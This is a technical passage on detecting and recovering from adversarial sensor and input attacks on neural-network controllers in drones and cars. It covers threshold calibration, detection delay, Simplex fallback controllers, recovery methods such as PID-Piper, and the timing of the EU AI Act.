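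Sensor noise can still force engineers to set a loose threshold, which leaves room for stealthy attacks. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) address this in *VIMU* by adding a moving average to CUSUM. Rapid gyroscope noise mostly cancels out in the average, but a lasting deviation remains, so they can tighten the threshold. They report that their detector finds more stealthy attacks than three earlier detectors. These monitors check physical sensors against a model of a drone's motion, so their results do not show how well CUSUM would work on a neural network's scores for FGSM or BIM attacks.

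### Calibrating the threshold

A score of 0.9 is rarely a 90% probability of attack. It is one only if the detector is calibrated, so that 90% of the inputs that receive 0.9 really are attacked, and if the mix of inputs matches the training data. The drone LSTM trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked samples. If attacks fill one step in 1,000, a score of 0.5 from such a detector, even one perfectly calibrated on its training data, corresponds to a 0.1% chance of attack. The score would have to reach 0.999 before an attack was as likely as not.

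Murguia and Ruths set the CUSUM threshold, τ, to give a target average run length, which is the mean number of clean steps before an alarm. The false alarm rate is 1 divided by the average run length. To calculate the average run length for a given τ, they split the range from 0 to τ into narrow bands and use the known distribution of clean scores to find the probability that the CUSUM value moves from each band to every other. They then adjust τ until the average run length matches the target.

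That calculation assumes independent Gaussian noise and an accurate linear model of the system. A neural network's scores satisfy neither condition, so its threshold has to come from recordings:

1. Record clean flights in the full range of expected weather, lighting and manoeuvres.
2. Run the complete detector on them, including any k-of-n rule or CUSUM.
3. Raise τ until the number of false alarms per hour is comfortably below the target.
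4. Fix τ, confirm the false alarm rate on separate clean flights, and only then measure the detection rate.

The first three steps need no attacked data, so the threshold does not depend on guesses about the attacker, but they do need enough clean data. If an engineer sets a single-step threshold at the highest of n independent clean scores, the next clean score exceeds it with a probability of about 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of one in 72,000 therefore requires about 72,000 clean scores, which takes at least an hour of flight.

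### Drift between simulation and field

A threshold is only valid while clean scores in operation resemble those in the calibration flights. When clean scores rise, the false alarm rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. Suppose a new camera raises the example detector's clean scores by half a standard deviation. Under the bell-curve assumption, a false alarm rate of 9% would rise to 20%, while a threshold set for one false alarm per hour would produce about eight per hour.

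Drift can also cause missed attacks, and probably did in Wang and colleagues' laboratory test. Their retrained LSTM scored 98.8% on rendered images of the mock-up, but 90.44% on photographs with the weakest attack. The 98.8% covers a mix of attack strengths, so part of the gap comes from the weaker attack. Checking only for false alarms would not have revealed the problem.

Normal events can also look like attacks. The VIMU monitor tolerates considerable wind, but Wang and colleagues exclude collisions and flight close to obstacles from its scope. A drone that works near walls would need calibration flights there.

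Operators can track drift by recording how often the score comes close to the threshold, since near misses are far more common than alarms. But recalibrating automatically on recent flights is risky. Axelsson warns that an attacker can teach a self-learning detector to accept an intrusion as normal, for example by gradually increasing the tampering. New calibration data should therefore come from flights the operator has good reason to believe were clean.

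### Counting attacks instead of frames

Most of the drone and spacecraft results are reported per step or per frame, but an operator needs to know how many attacks the detector catches in time. Suppose a detector faces 100 attacks of ten frames each and misses 130 of the 1,000 attacked frames, for a per-frame detection rate of 87%. It may have missed 13 attacks completely, or it may have caught all 100 after a frame or two.

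The mix of attacked and clean frames in a test also differs from that in operation. In the simulated spacecraft approaches, attacks covered more than half of all frames, with roughly 250 separate attacks in each 2,500-frame approach. Accuracy on such a sequence is weak evidence of how a detector will perform during hours without attacks.

Like point adjustment on the water-plant data, scoring by episode can inflate a detector's results, because a longer episode gives more chances for an alarm. Hickling and colleagues make this point when comparing their single-step results with the higher detection rates Tekgul and others reported for whole episodes. The example detector flags at least one step in over 99.9% of five-step attacks, but also in 38% of clean five-step periods. A useful report therefore gives the share of attacks caught before the detection deadline, the distribution of delays,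 and the number of false alarms per hour of clean operation, all with the same threshold and alarm rule.

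## Measuring the delay from attack to alarm

A rule that waits for three flags in a row delays the alarm by two control steps, and every other part of the detector adds its own delay. A published inference time measures only one of these delays, which is often a small part of the total.

### The parts of the delay

The time between an attack and the machine's response has six parts:

- **Sensing:** capturing a scan or image and delivering it to the computer.
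- **Feature generation:** computing the signal the detector reads, such as SHAP values.
- **Collection:** waiting until the window holds enough attacked steps to raise the score.
- **Inference:** running the detector network.
- **Confirmation:** waiting for further flags, if the alarm rule asks for them.
- **Hand-over:** passing the alarm to the controller and changing the command.

The first five make up the detection delay. Hand-over comes after the alarm, but the machine keeps moving during it. Sensing counts toward the delay only when the attacker works in front of the sensor, for example with a projector. If the attacker alters the digital image instead, the delay begins after sensing has finished.

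The table gives the known parts of the delay for three drone detectors. For the 2022 detectors, the collection time ranges from zero, if the first attacked image triggers the alarm, to four control steps, if all five are needed.

| Part | CNN, 2022 (Hickling and colleagues) | LSTM, 2022 (Hickling and colleagues) | LSTM, 2026 (Tufekci and Tunc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's decision, which SHAP values require | 0.052 s | 0.056 s | – |
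| Feature generation | 13.33 s | 0.019 s | – |
| Collection | 0–0.21 s | 0–0.22 s | 0.20–0.25 s |
| Inference | 0.162 s | 0.001 s | Under 0.025 s |
| Sum | 13.5–13.8 s | 0.08–0.30 s | 0.23–0.28 s |

At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the 2022 drone flies about 20 metres, the length of the whole course, while the computer prepares and runs the CNN. It flies 3 centimetres in the 0.02 seconds the LSTM takes.

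Those 3 centimetres do not include the collection time. Waiting for the fifth attacked image adds another 34 centimetres, and even then attacked images fill only half of the ten-step window. Hickling and colleagues do not report how many attacked steps the LSTM usually needs, so its real delay could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.30 seconds. Requiring three flags in a row before raising an alarm would add at least 0.11 seconds, over five times the computing time.

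The detector can also slow the policy down. In the team's pseudocode, the program computes the SHAP values and the score before moving to the next step. If it runs everything in that order, a control step takes 0.076 seconds instead of 0.056, and the drone flies 11 centimetres between decisions instead of 8. Running the detector in parallel avoids this delay, but the drone then starts carrying out each command before the detector has finished checking it.

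Most of the delay in the 2026 detector comes from collecting messages. Tufekci and Tunc estimate a total delay of 225 to 275 ms for the LSTM and 212 to 262 ms for the CNN. Both networks wait 200 to 250 ms for 20 messages, and the 13 ms difference between them is only about 5% of the total. The actual wait may be slightly longer, because the drone logged about 500,000 messages in 100 to 120 minutes, and at that rate 20 messages take 240 to 288 ms.

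Elsewhere in the paper, Tufekci and Tunc give a much shorter limit of about five messages plus the inference time, because a new window is ready after every five messages. That would be less than 90 ms, but it holds only if the network can recognise an attack when five or fewer of the 20 messages in a window are attacked. The team discarded every window that mixed normal and attacked messages, so the network was neither trained nor tested on such cases. Until someone tests them, the safer assumption is that detection needs a fully attacked window, which is complete 20 to 24 messages into the attack, depending on when the attack starts.

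### Delay and throughput

Throughput is the number of scores a detector can produce per second. On a Raspberry Pi, the 2026 LSTM can process 40 to 50 windows per second, while the drone's messages supply only 16 to 20. The detector keeps up with the messages, but its alarm still comes more than 200 ms after the attack begins.

Extra computers can raise throughput without reducing delay. About 260 copies of the 2022 CNN, each working on a different control step, could score every step of a flight, but each score would still arrive 13.5 seconds late. A single copy can examine only one five-image window every 13.5 seconds, so only about 3.5% of five-step attacks would overlap a window it examined.

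Low throughput causes delay when inputs have to queue. If an attacker floods the drone's link with 400 messages per second, the Raspberry Pi receives 80 windows per second but can process only about 45. After ten seconds, 350 windows are waiting, and the newest will wait almost eight seconds for its score. Tufekci and Tunc put a queue in front of their detector to prevent bottlenecks, but a queue only helps with short bursts. In a longer flood, the program has to skip old windows and score the newest one. They tested a flood attack on the drone but published only the power consumption during it, not the delay.

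### How late an alarm can be

Whether 0.3 seconds is fast enough depends on where the drone is. The detection deadline is the latest moment at which an alarm still leaves time to keep the system safe. For a drone flying straight at an obstacle, it is roughly:

deadline = (distance to obstacle − stopping distance) / speed − hand-over time

The attack by Hickling and colleagues had its strongest effect 1.5 metres from a pillar, where it changed the yaw rate by about 62 degrees per second at five of the seven bearings they tested. If the drone is flying at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.5 metres to stop and takes 0.1 seconds to hand over control, the deadline for the alarm at that distance is 0.57 seconds. The LSTM meets this deadline even if it needs all five attacked images, while the CNN misses it by 13 seconds. At 0.8 metres from the pillar, the deadline is 0.1 seconds, so the LSTM would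 have to raise the alarm on the first attacked image.

Real machines turn, accelerate and drift, so a straight-line formula is rarely enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate the deadline from a model of the machine's motion:

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + vₜ

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, u is the command, and v is an error of limited size that covers wind and flaws in the model. The matrices A and B describe how the current state and command determine the next state. The program works out which states the machine could reach under the worst possible commands. Computing that set exactly takes too long, so the program uses a box that is certain to contain it. The deadline is the last step before the box touches the unsafe region.

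For the drone at 1.5 metres, the unsafe region starts 1 metre ahead, because the drone needs the last half metre to stop. In each 0.05-second step it can fly 7.5 centimetres, or 8 with an error of 0.5 centimetres. It can therefore fly at most 96 centimetres in 12 steps, but up to 104 in 13. The deadline is 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds, less the time for hand-over.

The program starts this count from an old position estimate, because an attack may have falsified the recent ones. It uses an estimate only after the estimate has left the detection window without an alarm. With a ten-step window, the newest usable estimate is 11 steps old.

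Zhang and colleagues give a negative distance to an obstacle as an example of an unsafe state. With that definition, an alarm raised exactly at the deadline would come at the moment of the crash, so an engineer should extend the unsafe region by the stopping distance, as in the example above. CPS-VO's *Sensor Attack Detection and Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of a research project by Kong, one of Zhang's co-authors, sets a separate deadline for returning the system to a safe state.

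### Windows that follow the deadline

Akowuah and Kong point out in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that a detector that raised an alarm at every step would have no delay, but it would be unusable. They argue that a detector should accept more false alarms when the machine is close to danger and fewer when it is not. A detector with a fixed window cannot make this adjustment. If it judges one complete window at a time, it also cannot raise an alert until the window has elapsed. Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong aim to remove this drawback in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*.

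Zhang and colleagues make the window as long as the deadline, up to a preset maximum. At each step, their detector compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions, averages the errors over the window and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a fixed threshold.

The table shows the effect of window length in a simple case where clean errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations, and an attack shifts the readings by 3.

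| Window | Clean steps that trigger the alarm | Usual alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 13% | 1st attacked step |
| 4 steps | 2% | 2nd attacked step |
| 9 steps | 0.1% | 3rd attacked step |

The alarm usually comes well before the attack fills the window. Zhang and colleagues treat the window length as the longest possible delay, but that limit applies only to attacks the detector catches. A weak attack can keep the average below the threshold in every window and never trigger an alarm.

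If the window shrinks from 12 steps to 6, the older readings drop out before the shorter window has checked them, so the program also runs the six-step test at each of the previous seven steps. These extra runs take almost no time when the test only averages a few numbers, but seven extra runs of the 2026 LSTM would take 140 to 175 ms on a Raspberry Pi, and the deadline is already short at that point.

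Akowuah and Kong adjust the alarm rule rather than the network's input. A network with convolutional and recurrent layers predicts the next sensor readings, and a CUSUM test adds up the prediction errors. As the deadline gets closer, the program changes the bias, which is the amount the test subtracts at every step. If the threshold is 6 and an attack causes an error of 3 per step, then with a bias of 2 the total grows by 1 per step and passes the threshold at the seventh step. With a bias of 1, it grows by 2 per step and passes the threshold at the fourth. But if the average error without an attack is 0.8, a bias of 1 is only slightly above it, so false alarms become more common.

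Both teams report that their methods work as intended. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on several simulators and a small-scale autonomous vehicle, and found that longer windows tend to lower the false alarm rate but can make the detector miss its deadline. Akowuah and Kong used recorded sensor data from cars and found that changing the bias let the detector meet its deadlines with little effect on the number of missed attacks. However, they assume the attacker knows nothing about the detector. An attacker who knew how it worked could tamper slowly in open space, where the detector is least sensitive.

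Neither team tested a network that classifies inputs as clean or attacked. An LSTM or CNN trained only on ten-step windows may give unreliable scores on four-step windows, so a variable window would require training on every length. Adjusting the bias or the number of flags is simpler because the network and its input stay the same.

### Timing the detector on its own computer

A time measured on a workstation is a poor guide to the time on a drone, where the detector shares a small processor with other programs. Tufekci and Tunc measured their LSTM detector on two computers that drones commonly carry, and averaged the power figures over ten runs.

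| | Raspberry Pi 4 | Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Inference time per window | 20–25 ms | 8–12 ms |
| Windows per second | 40–50 | 80–120 |
| Processor cores in use | 3.5 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Power, no extra programs | 2.75 W | 3.22 W |
| Power, object detector only | 4.70 W | – |
| Power, LSTM detector, no attack | 5.07 W | 4.24 W |
| Power, LSTM detector, flood attack | 6.02 W | 4.53 W |

The detector adds 2.3 watts on the Raspberry Pi and 1.0 watt on the Jetson. Neither adds much to the load on the battery. If a drone uses 150 watts in flight, 2.3 watts is about 1.5% of that. The experiment has no power figures for the CNN, so it does not show which network uses less energy.

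The processor load is a bigger concern. On the Raspberry Pi, the attack detector needs more power than YOLOv8, the object detector that the team also ran. The paper reports no test with both programs running together, and the attack detector would probably take longer than 20 to 25 ms under those conditions.

The published inference times are also averages, which can hide rare delays. If 999 scores take 20 ms each and one takes 200 ms, the mean is 20.2 ms. At 20 decisions per second, that is 72 late scores per hour. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory access and caching can change the running time even when the number of operations stays the same. It uses "worst case" only for a maximum that has been proved or established exhaustively, not for the longest time observed in a test.

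A useful timing test has these steps:

1. Install the detector on the computer that will fly, with the policy, object detection, logging and radio all running.
2. Run it long enough for the processor to heat up, since many small computers slow down when they get hot.
3. Record when the sensor data arrive and when the controller receives the score or alarm, using the same clock for both. With a graphics processor, wait until it has finished before stopping the clock.
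4. Start attacks at random points within the window and count the attacked steps before each alarm.
5. Report the median, the 99.9th percentile, the slowest case and the number of missed deadlines.

The third step measures the whole chain because the stages' percentiles cannot simply be added to get the percentile for the chain. If two stages are each slow once in 1,000 decisions, they are rarely slow on the same one, so adding their 99.9th percentiles overstates the usual total. Adding their slowest times gives a safer planning figure. An hour at 20 decisions per second gives 72,000 measurements. If none is late and the measurements are independent, the true rate of late decisions is probably below one in 24,000.

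### What it costs to save time

The delay budget shows which parts of the delay are worth reducing. Eliminating the network's running time would shorten the 2026 LSTM's delay by only about a tenth.

Nearly all the time saved by the faster of the two 2022 detectors comes from reading a smaller signal instead of pixels. In principle, that signal could miss evidence that the pixels contain.

Checking less data can also make a detector more accurate if the attack is local. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies cars that share sensor data 10 to 20 times per second. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a nearby car by up to half a metre per frame, which changes only about 50 of 140,000 locations in the shared data. Other defences tested for comparison caught fewer than 13% of these attacks. A detector that checks only the objects relevant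 to the car's next move caught 58% to 84%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applies to each frame, the detector would raise a false alarm every one to two seconds. Such a detector can also miss tampering with objects it does not consider relevant.

Scoring after every message instead of every fifth would shorten the 2026 detector's delay by up to four messages, or 40 to 50 ms. Switching from the LSTM to the CNN would save less time. But scoring every message requires 80 to 100 scores per second, twice what the Raspberry Pi can manage and close to the Jetson's limit.

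A stateful LSTM updates one message at a time, so it processes each message once instead of four times as the windowed version does. If processing time is proportional to the number of messages, each update would take 1 to 1.25 ms on the Raspberry Pi. The LSTM could then easily score every message, but it would first have to be retrained for stateful use.

Pruning removes the weights or units that contribute least to a network. Removing single weights only replaces them with zeros, which ordinary software still multiplies by, whereas removing whole units makes the layers smaller. The 2026 LSTM has three layers of 50 units, and halving each layer would cut its multiplications by about 70% if it reads 70 values per message. The smaller network would also have less memory for detecting slow attacks.

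Tufekci and Tunc plan to try pruning but have not measured its effect yet. It may save less time than the drop in multiplications would imply. Their LSTM needs only about 1.3 million multiplications per window, and a Raspberry Pi 4 can do billions per second, so most of the 20 ms probably goes to software overhead, which pruning would not remove.

Detectors that compare each input with stored examples can save time by storing fewer examples. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) trained a small set of reference points instead of picking them from the training data. They needed up to 73 times fewer reference points for handwritten digits and up to 50 times fewer for CIFAR10, and report no loss of accuracy. The total time falls by a smaller factor, because the protected model must still compute the activations that the detector compares.

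Quantisation stores numbers with less precision, often using 8 bits instead of 32. At 8 bits, the 59,600 parameters of the 2022 drone LSTM would take up 60 kB instead of 238 kB. Many chips also process 8-bit numbers faster. However, rounding can erase small differences between clean and attacked inputs. If the input values range from −3 to 3, 8 bits give steps of about 0.024, so a smaller change may disappear.

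Rounding the final score is particularly risky. An 8-bit score between 0 and 1 has no value between 0.996 and 1, so an engineer could not set a threshold of 0.999. It is safer to keep the last layer at full precision and then recalibrate the threshold on clean flights.

Moving the 2026 LSTM from the Raspberry Pi to the Jetson at least halves its average inference time and frees two and a half cores, but shortens the total delay by only about 5%. Hardware matters more when the detector does not have to wait for a long window, as with the dedicated chips that check single messages on a car's network. A dedicated chip takes extra design work and makes the neural network harder to change later, since a larger one may not fit.

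**Check cheaply first.** A two-stage detector runs a fast test on every input and a slower one only on suspicious inputs. If the fast test takes t₁, the slow test takes t₂ and a share q of inputs goes on to the slow test, then:

average time = t₁ + q·t₂  and  slowest time = t₁ + t₂

If the fast test takes 1 ms, the slow test takes 30 ms and 5% of inputs go through both, the average is 2.5 ms, but a suspicious input still takes 31 ms. The slowest time has to meet the deadline, because attacked inputs are the ones that should go through both tests. The 2022 CNN therefore could not serve as a second stage for the LSTM, however rarely it ran. The second stage can also miss attacks that the first stage caught. If the fast test catches 95% of attacks and the slow test confirms 90% of those, the detector catches 85.5% overall.

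For the 2026 drone, a first stage that can raise an alarm by itself may shorten the delay most. Tufekci and Tunc describe a table of allowed flight states and commands. A program could use it to reject a landing command during take-off as soon as the message arrives, without waiting for 19 others. They list such a check as a baseline but give no scores for it. The check would miss replayed commands that fit the current state, so the LSTM would still have to detect them.

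Attackers can also slow a model down. Gu and colleagues describe inputs that make a model do far more work than usual, sometimes without changing its answer. An attacker who keeps triggering the fast test in a two-stage detector forces the slow test to run at every step, so the computer needs enough capacity to run both each time.

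## Connecting the alarm to the controller

Even a timely alarm protects nothing until a program or a person acts on it. *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on the same 30 missions with simulated drones and rovers, falsifying the position or rotation readings in each. All four methods detected every attack, but they differed in what happened after the alarm. One completed 25 missions, another completed 4, and two completed none.

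### Possible responses

| Response | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or hover | Room to stop and a trustworthy position | On an aircraft that needs airspeed, a spacecraft close to its target or a car in fast traffic |
| Slow down | A lower speed that is still safe | Near an aircraft's minimum flying speed |
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Knowledge of which sensor is wrong, and enough others | When several sensors are under attack |
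| Use predicted data | An accurate model and a recent trusted state | During long attacks or near moving obstacles |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Inputs the attacker has not falsified, and room to recover | When the switch comes too late |
| Call an operator | A working radio link and time | On fast machines, on jammed links and far from Earth |

In the 2022 drone study, the drone stops when the alarm goes off, which suits a quadcopter flying away from obstacles. An aeroplane on approach can't stop in mid-air, so it usually has to climb away and try again. A spacecraft keeps moving when its thrusters are off, so one that is 10 metres from a satellite and closing at 0.1 metres per second would hit it 100 seconds later. To stop, it has to fire its thrusters against its motion, using a speed estimate that the attack may have corrupted.

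A hovering drone that relies on GPS to hold its position will fly west at 1 metre per second if an attacker makes its GPS position drift east at that speed. Tufekci and Tunc's drone detector is designed to discard the suspicious command or data and then trigger a response such as an emergency landing or a return to the launch point. They suggest returning to base after GPS spoofing, but this is safe only if the drone has another way to navigate.

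Halving the drone's speed can roughly triple the time available to respond to an alarm. At 1.5 metres per second, the deadline for an alarm 1.5 metres from a pillar was 0.57 seconds. At half that speed, the stopping distance falls from 0.5 to 0.125 metres and the deadline grows to 1.7 seconds. A false alarm that only slows the drone adds little flight time, so an engineer could let a moderately high score slow the drone and reserve stopping or landing for a higher one.

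Predicted data can replace a sensor for a short time. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) uses a physical model to create virtual sensors, such as one for altitude. If every sensor is suspect, the drone flies on predictions alone. If the program can identify the falsified sensor, it keeps reading the others, which worked slightly better than using only predictions. But prediction errors grow quickly. An acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the position off by 5 centimetres after one second and by 5 metres after ten.

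The harder task is often to find out which sensor is wrong. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a method that keeps an estimate of the probability that each sensor has been compromised, and disables the suspect ones. When the estimate is uncertain, the method probes the system. For instance, a drone with two conflicting altitude readings could climb slightly and check which reading rises too.

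An operator can weigh evidence that no program has, but needs time. A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres if the operator takes five seconds to respond. The Mars lander could not wait for an operator, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Earth.

### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers have long used simple controllers to back up unproven ones. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller without safety guarantees normally runs the machine and a monitor determines when to switch to a simple, safe controller. Engineers first used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the system ran. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also switch back to the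 high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

The arrangement limits what the neural network may do, without requiring anyone to verify the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a practical complement to verification while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

The switch has to come while the simple controller can still recover. Control engineers call the set of states from which a controller reliably brings the system back its region of attraction. Take a drone flying straight at a pillar at distance d with speed v. If the fallback controller brakes at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a). The monitor checks once per control step T and the hand-over takes a time h, so it has to switch while:

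d ≥ v²/(2a) + v(T + h)

With v = 1.5 metres per second, a = 2.25 metres per second squared, T = 0.05 seconds and h = 0.1 seconds, the limit is 0.725 metres. At 0.6 metres, the drone hits the pillar even if the detector raises the alarm instantly.

Engineers have to prove that the region is safe, and a cautious proof gives a small region. The monitor then switches early, so the machine gets little benefit from its better controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues address this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Their system calculates the region during operation and chooses among several fallback controllers, and it stayed safe when they injected faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid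 unnecessary switches.

A standard Simplex monitor checks whether the machine is close to danger, which it can't do if its data are false. If an attacker makes the drone's position estimate show 3 metres to the pillar when the real distance is 0.8 metres, the monitor won't switch. A learned detector can signal that the estimate is unreliable. The monitor should then work from the last trusted position and assume the worst about what has happened since, as in the calculation of the detection deadline.

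The detector should serve only as an additional trigger for switching. Nobody has proved that it catches every attack, so a low score must not prevent a switch that the distance check would trigger.

The fallback controller also needs separate evidence that it works under attack. A simple braking rule is not vulnerable to a perturbation computed for the policy's neural network, but it brakes at the wrong moment if the attacker has falsified the laser scan it reads.

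### Acting on predicted images

Some systems combine detection with recovery. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, did this for policies that play Atari games:

1. A CNN predicts the current image from earlier images and the actions the policy took.
2. The policy processes both the real image and the predicted one, and gives a probability for each possible action in each case.
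3. The program adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm and uses the action probabilities from the predicted image.

Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the real image, but 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the predicted one. The absolute differences add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2, out of a possible 2. A steering policy has no such probabilities, but a program could directly compare its turn commands for the two images.

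Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million images per game, none of them attacked, so the method isn't tied to one attack algorithm. They tested it on five games with FGSM, BIM and a Carlini attack. In their graphs, the policy kept much of its score even when the attacker altered a large share of the images, but not when it chose random actions after an alarm. Each point is an average of only five games.

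During a long attack, the predictor also has to work from altered images. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the attacker computed the changes to fool the policy, not the predictor. They did not test an attacker who targets both. They also found that detection gets worse as the predictor becomes less accurate, and the view from a drone in wind is far harder to predict than an Atari screen. They expect the method to suit controlled settings, such as indoor robots, better than open environments.

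### An LSTM that takes over

PID-Piper uses an LSTM as the fallback controller. Most commercial drones and rovers steer with a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects an error according to its size, its history and its rate of change. A PID controller handles brief disturbances well but overreacts to a persistent false reading. In one test flight, GPS errors of up to 0.2 metres made a drone's commanded roll angle swing between −10 and 20 degrees.

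Dash and colleagues trained the LSTM to predict the PID controller's output, using missions without attacks. They removed the inputs that fluctuate most under attack, including raw GPS and motion-sensor readings. In flight, both controllers run at the same time, and the LSTM takes over when a CUSUM test on the difference between their outputs raises an alarm. The PID controller takes back control when the outputs agree again.

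The table shows the simulation results. CI, SRR and Savior are earlier methods, and Savior is the SAVIOR detector of Quinonez and colleagues.

| Method | Needless takeovers in 30 missions without attack | Missions these caused to fail | Attacked missions completed (of 30) | Missed the destination | Crashed or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| Savior | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
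| SRR | 6 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| PID-Piper | 3 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

A mission counted as complete if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination. PID-Piper's five failures came from attacks near the end of a mission, which left too little time to correct the course. On two real drones and a rover, it completed about 87% of attacked missions, although the team falsified the readings in software instead of using radio signals or sound.

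The comparison puts CI and Savior at a disadvantage. Both detectors originally triggered a fail-safe mode, such as landing, and Dash and colleagues themselves extended them to take control. The zeros therefore show that a model accurate enough to detect an attack may be far too inaccurate to steer with.

PID-Piper also reverses the Simplex arrangement, using the well-understood controller in normal flight and an unverified neural network in an emergency. Dash and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows the LSTM or its training data could craft adversarial inputs for it. Their pseudocode resets the takeover at the start of every control cycle, which contradicts the paper's text, so anyone rebuilding the system should follow the text.

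### Attacks on several sensors or commands

PID-Piper's threat model excludes attacks on all sensors at once. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) later tested it alongside a method called DeLorean. Both completed every simulated mission when the attacker falsified one sensor, but PID-Piper always crashed when the attacker falsified three or more. Averaged across all numbers of falsified sensors, DeLorean completed 94% of missions and PID-Piper 24%. Before relying on a recovery result, an engineer should therefore ask how many sensors an attacker can reach.

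Newer systems correct the data or the commands continuously, without waiting for an alarm. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate a drone's true physical state from its recent sensor readings, including falsified ones. *ASGARD* instead corrects the policy's commands. With one of the drone's four commands corrupted, it completed 95% of missions without a crash, compared with 50% for ARMOR and 40% for an unprotected policy. With all four corrupted, it completed 67% and the other two completed none. ARMOR is designed to defend against false sensor readings, not corrupted commands, so this test is weak evidence of how well it does its own task.

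Detection and recovery are often studied separately. Sahu and colleagues built a detector for use in cars, but its alarms do not trigger any response. *MDRC* (2026) restores data for traffic-signal controllers after an attack on their sensors, but assumes that a separate detector has already raised the alarm. Connecting two such systems would require new tests, because late and false alarms would change the recovery results.

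### When a false alarm is the hazard

The PID-Piper experiment shows how much harm a false alarm can do. In missions without an attack, CI took over in 7 of 30, and all 7 failed. PID-Piper took over in 3 of 30 and completed all 3. Dash and colleagues count a false positive only when the mission fails, so they report a false-positive rate of 0% for PID-Piper. By the usual definition, it raised at least three false alarms in about 90 minutes of flight. Even with no failures in 30 missions, its true failure rate could be almost 10%.

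A detector makes a machine safer only if it prevents more harm from attacks than its false alarms cause. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per hour, each alarm triggers an emergency stop, and one stop in 1,000 ends in a crash. The false alarms then cause an average of ten crashes in 10,000 hours. If only one real attack happens in that time, the detector can prevent at most one crash. Either fewer false alarms or a gentler response would reduce the harm. If only one response in 100,000 led to a crash, the same alarms would cause an average of 0.1 crashes over the same period.

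Excessive caution can also cause failures without any alarm. One driving model ran out of time on an undisturbed drive, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a built-in safety controller.

### Provoked alarms

If an alarm makes a machine halt, an attacker can stop the machine by setting off the detector, without fooling the policy. The change to the input doesn't have to be subtle. In the car study, the detector recognised every image blurred by sound. If the car made a safe halt after each alarm, a response Sahu and colleagues suggest, anyone with the right loudspeaker could stop it in traffic. A detector that recognised the blur more often would make this attack more reliable.

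Landing after every alarm can be even worse, because bringing the drone down may be the attacker's goal. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* describes such attackers and cites Iran's claim to have used a cyberattack against a US RQ-170 drone.

An attacker can also provoke an alarm to force a switch to the fallback controller, then exploit that controller's weaknesses. If the program responds to an alarm by ignoring a sensor, the attacker could make an accurate sensor look suspicious so that the machine relies on a falsified one.

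Several design choices reduce what an attacker gains by triggering the alarm. The machine can continue at lower speed on the fallback controller, so that an alarm alone doesn't end the mission. The program can require evidence from an independent sensor before a step that is hard to reverse, such as landing. It can also require a minimum period of normal readings before switching back, since an attacker could otherwise make the machine alternate rapidly between controllers. None of these measures should delay emergency braking triggered by the distance check.

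### What current rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks providers must address. The law requires, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks, so detection is only one part of the task. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used.

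These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027. This date matters for AI that acts as a safety component in a water or electricity supply. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I.

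The Act lists cars and unmanned aircraft in Section B of the same annex. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to them directly, but EU lawmakers must consider its requirements when writing rules for those sectors. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance on machine learning as a concept paper in 2024 and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in 2025. The standard closest to the Simplex arrangement is ASTM F3269, which describes how to use run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

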